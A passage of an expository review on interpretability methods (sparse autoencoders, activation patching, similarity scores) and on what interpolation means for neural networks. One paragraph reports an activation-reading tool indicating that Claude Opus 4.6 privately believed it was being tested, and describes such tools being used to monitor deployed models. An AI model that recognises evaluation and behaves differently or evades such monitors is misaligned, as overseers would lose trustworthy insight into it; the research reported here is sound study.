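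Choosing from a large set of features creates a similar problem, because some will match almost any concept by chance. In sparse probing, researchers look for the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Korznikov and colleagues did this with autoencoders of 73,728 features. In one comparison, the best features of a normal autoencoder gave an average accuracy of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. An autoencoder whose input weights were random and fixed, so that training could not change what each feature responded to, reached 0.65. The network's activations still carried the information in both cases, so this control weakens only the claim that the autoencoder had isolated the concept.

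### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Changing the activations is a more demanding check because it tests whether the network uses the information they carry. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on input A, saves some of its activations, and copies them into a run on input B. If the copied activations carry a property of A that the network uses, the output for B should change to reflect that property.

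Subspace patching copies only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction v, of length one:

h_new = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)·v

This is more precise, and it can also mislead, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. A made-up network with three hidden units is enough to see how. For an input x, its units are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and its output is 2·h₂ + h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so h₃ does all the work. Let A be the input 1 and B the input 0.

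| Copied from A into B | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| h₁ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| h₃ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (½, ½, 0) | 1 |

The direction in the last row involves only the two units that play no part in the computation, yet the result looks like a complete success. A and B differ along that direction because of h₁. Copying the difference pushes h₂ to ½, a value it never normally has, which changes the output. Ablation would not expose the mistake, because removing the same direction from A's activations leaves (½, −½, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0, as would happen if the direction mattered.

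Researchers often find such directions by searching for the one that changes the output most, so the search may well select a mixture like this one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports the same effect in a real language model, on sentences where the model must identify which of two people receives something. Researchers can detect this effect by patching the direction's components separately, as in the second and third rows of the table, or by checking whether the network ever produces activations like the patched ones.

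In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the paper's definition of an illusion also rules out explanations that most people would accept, and that the cases found in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network does not settle the disagreement, because a real network may have few units as inactive as h₂. But it does show that producing exactly the predicted change in the output is not enough to trust a reading. The character-counting result is better supported because Gurnee and colleagues swapped in average activations from other character counts, which are closer to what the model produces by itself.

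Random features can also pass intervention tests. One standard test changes a single fact about a city, so that the model puts Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts stay the same, such as that people in Paris speak French. Normal autoencoders scored between 0.72 and 0.74 in most of the settings Korznikov and colleagues tried. Autoencoders whose directions had to stay near their random starting points did at least as well, reaching 0.78, and those with fixed random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62. The test includes a training step that selects which features to change. With tens of thousands to choose from, this step can build a good edit from features that mean little individually.

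### New seeds and new data

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. If the features belong to the network, changing the seed should not change them much.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend heavily on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of each pair as well as possible, once by the weights that read each feature and once by the weights that write it. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of them. Those with about 32,000 features, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared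 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other run had no similar feature. A sensible description therefore does not guarantee that a second run would find the same feature.

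The share depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% agreement, using smaller dictionaries and the standard ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a full list of what the model "truly" uses.

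Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few in between. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

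Even the unstable features were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, though they divided it differently. The three features at 120° from the previous section show how this can happen. One run might produce directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane. But the nearest directions are 60° apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule the two runs have no features in common. Both runs therefore recover the same plane, but what the first feature means depends on the run.

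The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on less data rebuilt the activations almost as well as the reference, and automatic scoring often rated their features just as interpretable. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that features will stabilise as the data grows, provided that the training objective has a single best dictionary. The plane with two equally good sets of directions has no single best dictionary, so more data would not help there.

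The choice of training text can affect which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns more than the random seed does. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a LessWrong post, changing the training dataset altered the set of features more than any other change tested.

Features that recur could still be wrong, and this can only be measured directly with activations whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues made such activations by mixing 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. One popular design explained roughly 67% of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK design recovered 99.9%, although it was among the less stable designs in Paulo and Belrose's comparison. When some features were far more common than others, as they are in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs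 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common features. Rare concepts are therefore the most likely to be missing from a dictionary even though the network represents them.

All of these experiments kept the network fixed and retrained the tool. Retraining the network tests whether a finding about one model holds for others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a mechanism can recur in several senses. It might do the same job in each network, appear at the same time in training, or be in the same place. Trott followed attention heads that look back at the previous token, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads emerged at about the same point every time, after roughly a thousand training steps or two billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more. A claim that names a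 particular head can therefore be correct about the network it came from but is unlikely to transfer to another, even when the mechanism does.

### Pictures in two dimensions

Any two-dimensional picture of a representation leaves most of it out, because activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun tested what gets lost, using data whose shape they knew exactly.

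They took the corners of a hypercube, the equivalent of a cube in more dimensions. In eight dimensions it has 2⁸ = 256 corners, each a list of eight numbers that are all 1 or −1. No corner lies inside the convex hull of the others, which means that no weighted average of the other corners can equal it. For example, the numbers in the corner made up entirely of 1s add up to 8. Every other corner has at least one −1, so its numbers add up to at most 6, and the numbers in any weighted average of those corners also add up to at most 6. By symmetry, the same is true of every corner.

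The researchers then drew the corners in two dimensions with eight popular methods, including t-SNE and multidimensional scaling. In every picture, many corners appeared in the middle of the cloud. The simplest kind of picture is a flat shadow of the hypercube. Its outline is a polygon with at most 16 corners, so at least 240 of the 256 points must fall within the hull of the rest. No corner of the hypercube is a blend of its neighbours, but someone looking at the plot would conclude that most of them are.

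Most of these methods aim to keep nearby points together, and do not guarantee that a structure inside another will still appear inside it in the plot. A plot can suggest a hypothesis that the researcher then checks in the full space. The danger is in using the plot to infer a property that the method was not designed to preserve.

Plots can also hide structure. Principal component analysis, another common method, plots activations along the directions in which they vary most. Suppose two units vary widely for reasons unrelated to the category of the input, while a third is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. The plot will show the first two units, with cats and dogs mixed together, even though a linear probe would separate them without error. A plot without visible clusters is therefore very weak evidence that a layer lacks semantic structure.

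### Similarity scores

Researchers sometimes judge a representation by comparing it with one they already trust, such as one from another network or an animal's brain. A popular method, representational similarity analysis, measures how far apart each system's activity is for every pair of images. The score is the correlation between the two systems' lists of distances. Since only distances matter, the systems can have completely different parts.

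A high score can arise between systems that respond to different things. Suppose one system records only how shiny an object is and the other only how round it is:

| Object | Shininess | Roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 |
| Balloon | 9 | 8 |
| Light bulb | 10 | 9 |
| Rubber ball | 1 | 10 |
| Steel knife | 10 | 0 |

For the dog, the balloon and the light bulb, the pairwise distances are 9, 10 and 1 in the first system and 8, 9 and 1 in the second, so the correlation is above 0.99. For the light bulb, the ball and the knife, the correlation is −0.41, although neither system has changed. The first correlation is high because the shiny objects in that set also happen to be round.

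Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, produced this effect in real networks. They trained one copy of the image classifier VGG-16 on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and another on the same photographs with one pixel altered in a position that revealed the category. The second network learned to rely completely on the pixel, and its accuracy fell from perfect to close to chance when the pixel was missing.

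The researchers positioned each category's pixel so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image. On images with the pixel, the two networks were about as similar as two normally trained ones. Other arrangements gave a much lower similarity score. The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, using a small patch in place of the pixel. A network that relied only on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

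Dujmović and colleagues argue that a similar effect can arise without specially placed pixels, because ordinary categories come in families. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so a network that uses only texture may arrange the categories much like one that uses only shape. There is also a more basic disagreement about what the score is for. Some researchers regard the pattern of distances as the representation itself, in which case the two networks really were alike on the images with the pixel. Even so, testing on images where the rival features don't vary together, like the ball and the knife, would have shown that one network fails without the pixel, which could not be seen from the score.

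### How the laboratories responded

These results have changed what large laboratories try to do. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders. An ordinary linear probe on a language model's activations detected harmful requests better than probes on autoencoder features did, most clearly when the requests were unlike those in the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, described the same team's wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards specific problems where it could measure progress.

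Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components. It now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says this is partly because a complete account has proved difficult, and partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Investigators also increasingly need to know what was happening inside a model when it misbehaved.

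Both teams continue to work on reading representations. Sparse autoencoders can be poor at detecting a known concept and still be good at suggesting unknown ones, as they were for the character-counting curve. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description. As with sparse autoencoders, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions. When the tool indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, the researchers checked the finding with independent methods. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for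 monitoring its models in use, although Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

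## In what sense neural networks interpolate

Interpolation means estimating a value that lies between known values. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can make a good guess about one o'clock. A guess about midnight would be extrapolation, which is usually riskier. Many researchers describe neural networks as interpolation methods, often implying that they will fail on inputs that do not lie between their training examples, but whether they will fail depends on what "between" means.

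Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, describes supervised learning, training on examples with known answers, as "a high-dimensional interpolation problem". The right output is known at the training examples, and the network has to produce it everywhere else. It can do this only if the right outputs vary in some regular way, and Mallat points out that every learning method relies on an assumption of this kind.

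Others use "interpolation" to describe a limit on what neural networks can do. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, write that the successes of machine learning in speech and vision rest on interpolative data, whereas science often needs extrapolation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that networks generalise poorly outside the space that their training examples cover. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, describes networks as capable of "local generalisation", which works near the training examples and gets worse with distance. Defenders of interpolation argue, in a view known as "direct fit", that dense enough training data leaves few gaps.

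### Five meanings

These writers do not all mean the same thing. At least five claims go by the name of interpolation:

| Sense | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact fit | The network makes no error on its training examples |
| Convex hull | The new input is a weighted average of training inputs, with weights that are not negative and sum to one |
| Latent manifold | The new input lies between training inputs along a curved surface of few dimensions |
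| Closeness | The new input is near at least one training input |
| Weighted sum | The output for the new input is a sum of contributions from the training examples |

Mallat's description most nearly matches exact fit with regular behaviour between the examples. Chollet's is about closeness. Marcus's claim concerns the region that the examples cover. That region could be a convex hull, a manifold or a neighbourhood, and the choice matters a great deal.

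We can infer very little about how a network handles new inputs from an exact fit to its training data. The two small networks that detect "exactly one input is on" both fit their four training examples exactly but give different outputs for (½, ½), even though this point is the average of those examples and so lies inside their convex hull. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, mentions a more extreme case, in which image classifiers reach perfect training accuracy on images with random labels, where there is no rule to generalise. A network can also generalise well without an exact fit, as Poole and Mackworth's digit network did well on new images despite mislabelling some of its training images.

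### Inside or outside the convex hull

For pins on a board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. A new point is outside the hull exactly when, in some direction, it lies further out than every training point. On a line there are only two directions to check, but in a space with thousands of dimensions a point can stick out in far more ways.

Balestriero and colleagues put a number on this for training points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull if there are fewer training points than

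N = 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 20 this is 1,024 ÷ 20, or about 51 points. For d = 100 it is about 10¹³. A small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection has 3,072 dimensions, and the formula gives a number 459 digits long.

Balestriero and his co-authors also state the converse, that a new point will almost certainly be inside the hull once there are more than N training points. In fact this takes far more than N points, which strengthens their case. The 1988 theorem behind the formula concerns when any of the random points first falls inside the hull of the others, which happens long before the hull fills most of the ball. In 20 dimensions, half of the ball's volume lies beyond about 97% of its radius. For a new point that far out, fewer than two in a trillion random points lie further out in the same direction, so 51 points have practically no chance of enclosing it.

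Images don't fill a ball evenly, so the researchers also counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images in real collections. When they used only a few pixels many did, but the share fell roughly exponentially as they added more. They then did the same with the internal representations of ResNet18, a classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 activations at random and found these shares of test images inside the hull:

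| Images | 10 activations | 20 activations | 30 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

An image outside the hull on 30 activations is also outside on all 512, because a weighted average that matched all 512 would match any 30 of them. For CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 with random weights gave 88%, 23% and 0%, almost the same figures as the trained one. Training therefore hardly changed hull membership, although it greatly improves classification.

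Yousefzadeh had already found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull in pixel space. For CIFAR-10, the same was true in a 64-dimensional layer of a trained classifier. The images were not very far from the hull. The most distant CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units away, while two training images are on average 4,838 units apart. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation, and distinguishes it from leaving the scope of the training data altogether, as a shoe classifier would if given scans of liver tumours.

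Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but argues that it describes the wrong space. Suppose two units have activations (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle of an object in a picture. Training pictures at 0° and 90° give (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new picture at 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71). The coordinates of any weighted average of the two training points add up to 1, but these add up to about 1.41, so the new point is outside the hull. Its angle, however, is halfway between the two training angles.

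Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They placed data along a one-dimensional curve and found that the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bent through. Their result is correct for the hull, but it does not show whether the hull or the position along the curve matters for the network.

Bonnasse-Gahot trained several small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. An autoencoder compressed the 128 activations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then rebuilt them. Feeding the rebuilt activations into the rest of the classifier showed how much useful information the compression had kept. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and the more accurate classifiers needed fewer. Other researchers have tried to use this pattern to predict generalisation. In the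 compressed spaces, nearly all the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

With 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so it was possible to check whether being inside helped. Bonnasse-Gahot used both hull membership and distance to the nearest training image to predict whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance accounted for most of the predictive power, while the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets.

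Balestriero, Yousefzadeh and their co-authors have shown that image classifiers are right about images that almost all lie outside the hull of the training examples, both in pixels and in raw activations, so membership of the hull cannot explain why the classifiers work. Bonnasse-Gahot has shown that the same kind of image can lie between training examples in a compressed description that keeps the information needed for classification. This is weaker support for interpolation than it seems, because tens of thousands of points in four dimensions leave little room outside their hull. A picture of something completely new might well fall inside it too, and Bonnasse-Gahot did not test any such pictures.

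The result about distance is more useful, but it has a second explanation. Badly written digits are unusual, so they are far from the training examples, and they are also hard to read. Even a classifier that had learned the right rule for every digit might therefore become less accurate with distance.

### Near in one space, far in another

Transformers that write short programs give a cleaner test of closeness, because the experimenter can list every possible program. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, generated about seven million arithmetic programs with up to six operations, such as addition, sine and square root. They trained a transformer to write a program from 1,000 pairs of its inputs and outputs. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced all 1,000 outputs.

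They measured the distance between programs in two ways, by comparing the structure of the code and by comparing the shapes of the graphs the programs draw. For each measure, they trained on programs from the central 80% of the space and tested either on other central programs or on the outer 20%.

The transformer solved 13.1% of test programs with unfamiliar graphs at the first attempt, the same as for familiar graphs. Its success rate fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%, when the code structure was unfamiliar. So it could extrapolate to new behaviour without a lower success rate, but not to new code. A program with familiar code and an unfamiliar graph counts as interpolation when measured by its code and extrapolation when measured by its graph.

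In separate tests where the mix of programs differed from the training mix, the programs the transformer solved were on average closer to a training program than the ones it failed. There was almost no gap when training and test programs came from the same varied mix. Voigt and colleagues take the gap as a sign that transformers retrieve and blend familiar solutions. Their models had only two to eight layers and had to write the program without working through intermediate steps, so the result is weak evidence about how well a large model can do when it uses such steps.

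### Outputs as weighted sums

The weighted-sum sense is different because it follows from the way gradient descent works. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, derived the result in 2020. Write f(x) for the network's output for an input x, and g(x) for the list of numbers that describe how fast f(x) would change as each weight increased. With N training examples and squared error, the loss is the average of (f(xₙ) − yₙ)², where yₙ is the right answer for example n. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights θ change at the rate

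dθ/dt = (2/N) · Σ (yₙ − f(xₙ)) · g(xₙ)

where the sum runs over the training examples. Each example pushes the weights in the direction that would correct its own error. These pushes also change the output for every other input. To find the change for an input x, multiply the change in each weight by that weight's effect on f(x), and add up the results:

df(x)/dt = (2/N) · Σ (yₙ − f(xₙ)) · K(x, xₙ)

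K(x, xₙ) = g(x) · g(xₙ)

K measures how far the same changes of weights affect both inputs. It is large and positive if a correction for xₙ also raises the output for x, and zero if the correction leaves x alone. Adding up the changes from the start of training to the end gives

f_end(x) = f_start(x) + (2/N) · Σ ∫ (yₙ − f(xₙ)) · K(x, xₙ) dt

The final output is the output before training plus one contribution from each training example. An example contributes a lot if the network was wrong about it for a long time and if K linked it strongly to x. The path kernel is Domingos's name for the total of K over training.

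The formula requires that the output vary smoothly with the weights, that every step use all the training examples, and that the steps be infinitely small. It doesn't require x to be near any training example, or the network to be good at its task.

A network can interpolate in the weighted-sum sense while extrapolating arbitrarily far in the other senses, as a model with a single weight shows. Let f(x) = w·x, where w starts at 0, and suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct answer 2. Here g(x) = x, so K(x, 1) = x. Training moves w from 0 to 2, and the formula gives f(x) = 0 + 2·x. For the input 100, the model outputs 200, which is right if the rule is doubling. That output is a weighted sum over the training data, though the only training input, 1, is far from 100.

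Kernel machines, which are older methods that predict with weighted sums, use a fixed measure of similarity chosen in advance. In a network, the similarity measure K depends on the current weights, so training also determines which examples count as similar.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to practical training, which uses finite steps and a random batch of examples at each step. It covers plain stochastic gradient descent and three common variants, including Adam. The extended formulas describe the average output over the random choice of batches, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the step size, or to its square root for Adam. The proofs still assume smoothness, which ReLU networks have only within regions where the same units stay active.

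Guo and colleagues also measured how K changes during training. In one test, a network had to separate points on a circle from points in a slightly smaller disc inside it. For a point near the boundary, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance included both classes. By the end of training, most of the 100 nearest points as measured by K belonged to the same class. In another test, the target was a square wave, which jumps between two values. Inputs on either side of a jump were almost equal but far apart as measured by K.

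The same approach gave some warning of failure on new kinds of input. A network trained on handwritten digits was fairly accurate on printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8, but poor on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher when the printed digits were more similar to the training examples, as measured by K. Letters had low similarity to every digit.

Guo and colleagues conclude from these results that the network mainly memorises and interpolates. The experiments support that conclusion only for small networks with narrow training data. The formula alone cannot establish it, because the same formula holds equally for the model that learned to double.

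### Straight lines beyond the data

A network's behaviour far from its data depends heavily on the functions inside its units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off, and its output changes in a straight line when it is on. A ReLU network therefore bends only where a unit switches on or off, and past the last bend it continues in a straight line forever.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained ReLU networks on f(x) = x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Near x = 3 the curve has a slope of about 6, so beyond x = 3 the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. This line gives 27 at x = 6, where the right answer is 36, and 51 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100.

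The network is also made of straight pieces inside the training range, but there they are short enough to look like a curve. For x², a straight piece of width h that meets the curve at both ends is wrong by at most h²/4. The error is therefore up to 0.25 for a piece one unit wide, and halving the width divides it by four. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The largest benefit came from better placement of the bends, since the number of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12.

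Units that never switch on during training can also cause errors on new inputs. Guo and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units on y = 2x + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. In one version, the sixth unit switched on only for inputs above 2, so no training example activated it and gradient descent never adjusted it. Above 2, the unit's starting weights still affected the output, and the test error stayed higher than in a version where all six units switched on within the training range.

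Networks with other activation functions fail differently outside the training range. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that networks built from tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper and a lower limit, flatten out to a constant as the input moves away from that range. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, usually continued in straight lines at both ends. According to research by Kang and colleagues that Rocha and colleagues summarise, networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as large classifiers, tend towards a constant answer as the inputs become less like the training data. That answer is close to the best guess that ignores the input.

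A ReLU network extrapolates well when the straight lines it extends beyond the training data match the true function. For example, |x| consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, and a network trained on a range that includes the corner continues it with almost no error. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This may be right for predicting exact quantities far from the data, but it is too strict for classification, where an output only has to fall on the right side of a boundary.

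The training data may not even determine how a network fails. Kutz and colleagues trained the same network 1,000 times, starting from different random weights, on a noisy wave with a sloping trend. Every run fitted the training range from 20 to 40 about equally well. Over the range from 0 to 50, the typical error varied from about 29 in the best run to 185 in the worst.

### Coordinates that bring far points near

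In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network of tanh units on sin(x) for x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Inside the training range, its average error was 0.3% of the average size of the right answers. Beyond that range, the error was 155.9%, worse than answering zero every time, because the network levelled off instead of continuing the wave. A ReLU network that fitted the training range well would instead continue in a straight line. Since the slope of sin(x) at π is −1, that line would reach about −6.3 at 3π, where the right answer is 0.

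The researchers then trained an identical network on the same examples, but gave it the two numbers (sin x, cos x) instead of x. The error was 0.3% both inside and outside the training range. The new coordinates wrap the number line around a circle, so x = 2π + 0.5 ≈ 6.78, which is far outside the range, has the same coordinates as x = 0.5, about (0.48, 0.88). Every test point lands on part of the circle that the training points already cover, so the network is interpolating on the circle even when x is outside the training range.

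This result is unimpressive as learning, because the first of the two coordinates is the answer. Aguilar and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which the label at each position in a sequence came from a random table that repeated every 64 positions. One transformer received each position as a point on a circle, with one full turn every 64 positions. This input identified only which positions were equivalent, so the transformer still had to learn the table. It made no errors on positions beyond the training range, whereas a transformer with the standard wave-based encoding of position got 98.4% of them wrong, hardly better than guessing. Both were perfect within the training range.

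The same thing can happen with photographs. The researchers trained a classifier to find tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes from three hospitals. They scored it by how often it ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one. It scored 0.998 on images from the training hospitals but 0.754 on images from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently. The researchers then converted all the images to a common stain, which removed the difference in colour and brought the other hospital's images close to the training images. After retraining, the classifier scored 0.984 on the other hospital's images.

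Good coordinates may still leave test points far from the training data, and a network can then fail. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass, and taking logarithms turns the law into a weighted sum. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to known planets close to their stars and tested them on planets further out. Ordinary linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, not much better than the 79.0% it had without them. Taking logarithms makes the law linear but leaves the distant planets outside the training range, where the regression has to continue along the correct straight line but the network can depart from it.

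Performance on the training range is a poor guide to which coordinates are right. Consider the polynomial

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Between −π and π the curve never differs from sin(x) by more than 0.01, but at 3π it is nearly 800. With perfect measurements one could tell the two apart. Aguilar and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, with 100 measurements and typical noise of 0.1, any method of choosing between them would be right at most about 53% of the time for at least one of the curves. Collecting data just past the edge of the range is much more informative. In trials without such heavy noise, choosing coordinates by their error on a strip just outside the training range picked the circle every time, while ordinary cross-validation inside the range picked it in 81.3% of trials.

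In all these examples a person chose the coordinates. In a deep network, the early layers supply coordinates to the later ones, so whether a new case counts as interpolation for the later layers depends on what the early layers have learned. An unfamiliar photograph may be far from every training example in pixels but close to many of them in a hidden layer. The experiment with the circle and the disc shows that training can change which examples are close together to suit the task. Training does not always find the arrangement that would carry over to new data. When Aguilar and colleagues had the networks learn the period of the repeating table, the networks could represent the correct period, but training from random starting weights did not reliably find it.

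## The argument from missing structure to poor generalisation

Aguilar and colleagues knew which regularity their circular coordinates carried, because they had chosen the coordinates themselves. For most trained networks, nobody knows in advance which regularities the layers have picked up, if any. Researchers look inside to find out, and if they find nothing they recognise, it is tempting to expect failures on unfamiliar inputs. We can set out the reasoning behind that expectation as four premises and a conclusion:

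- P1: To do well where training data are thin, a network must apply a regularity that holds there.
- P2: A network that applies a regularity carries an internal structure corresponding to it.
- P3: Our methods would probably show that structure.
- P4: Our methods show none.
- Conclusion: The network probably relies on local interpolation, meaning that it answers from nearby training examples, and will fail where data are thin.

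If a good search finds no structure in a network's representations, there is probably none there. Without that structure, the network is not using a regularity, so it has no basis for answering correctly where training examples are scarce. This conclusion applies only where examples are scarce, because a network with no general rule could still be right where they are dense.

### Covering the world with examples

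Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains and artificial networks mostly operate without general rules. They compare learning to evolution, which fits animals to their surroundings without using any theory of how wings work. Similarly, a network with millions of weights can fit millions of real examples closely and handle each new case locally, such as by averaging the nearest examples. Hasson and his co-authors call this direct fit. It works in the "interpolation zone", the region that the training examples cover densely, and they accept that it fails outside it.

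They demonstrated this with a network of three hidden layers and about 180,000 weights. When trained on a sine wave between −5 and 5, it was accurate inside that range and poor outside it, like Aguilar and colleagues' network. The researchers then replaced the wave beyond −5 and 5 with an arbitrary wandering curve and trained the same network on 30,000 points from −15 to 15. It predicted new points accurately over the whole range. The formula for a sine wave described the original data perfectly, but it would not have predicted the curve over most of the new range.

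Their main real example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015. It turns a colour picture of 220 × 220 pixels, which is 145,200 numbers, into a list of 128 numbers. Training compares a picture *a* with another picture *p* of the same person and a picture *n* of someone else:

loss = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m)

where f is the network and m is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the stranger's picture is further from *a* than the same person's picture is, by at least the margin. After training on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, FaceNet could also recognise people who were not in the training set, and it scored 95–99% on common benchmarks.

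Hasson and colleagues attribute this success to the density and variety of the training faces, which leave almost any new face surrounded by familiar ones. They expect that the same network would do badly on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones. They also predict that training it on about 5,000 people, roughly as many as a person can recognise, would bring its performance down to human level.

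Besides dense data, Hasson and colleagues require a structured world, a network with many dimensions in which to encode it, an objective that rewards useful distinctions, and training that keeps the network from fitting noise. If all this holds, they see little point in searching the 128 numbers for simple features that a psychologist could name. They call a network a "glass box" because we already know its architecture, learning rule and objective, and they regard any readable rule inside it as a by-product of the data.

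The direct-fit view is compatible with P1, but on this view P1 matters less often, because more data leave fewer regions where examples are sparse. Someone who holds the view can agree that a network without rules will fail on inputs far from its examples, and add that a well-trained face recogniser seldom receives such inputs.

"Dense" is harder to define for faces. Hasson and colleagues suggest that faces vary in more than 100 dimensions. If there were 100 independent features, each either high or low, they would form 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, whereas 200 million pictures can cover every combination of at most 27 features. Even the closest of 200 million random faces would typically differ from a new face in more than 20 of the 100 features. Real features vary together, which reduces the number of combinations considerably. Still, FaceNet probably needs something that applies across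 combinations, such as treating a change of lighting in much the same way for every face. That would be a regularity in the sense of P1, even if nobody could identify it in the 128 numbers.

Some things are rare however much data we collect. *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (2022) studies data in which many subcategories have only a handful of training examples each, but together make up a significant share of the data. In its mathematical model, features learned from common subcategories also help to classify the rare ones. Once a network has learned these features, even a method that copies the label of the nearest training example generalises almost perfectly. Copying the label is interpolation, but it works only because the learned features capture regularities in the data.

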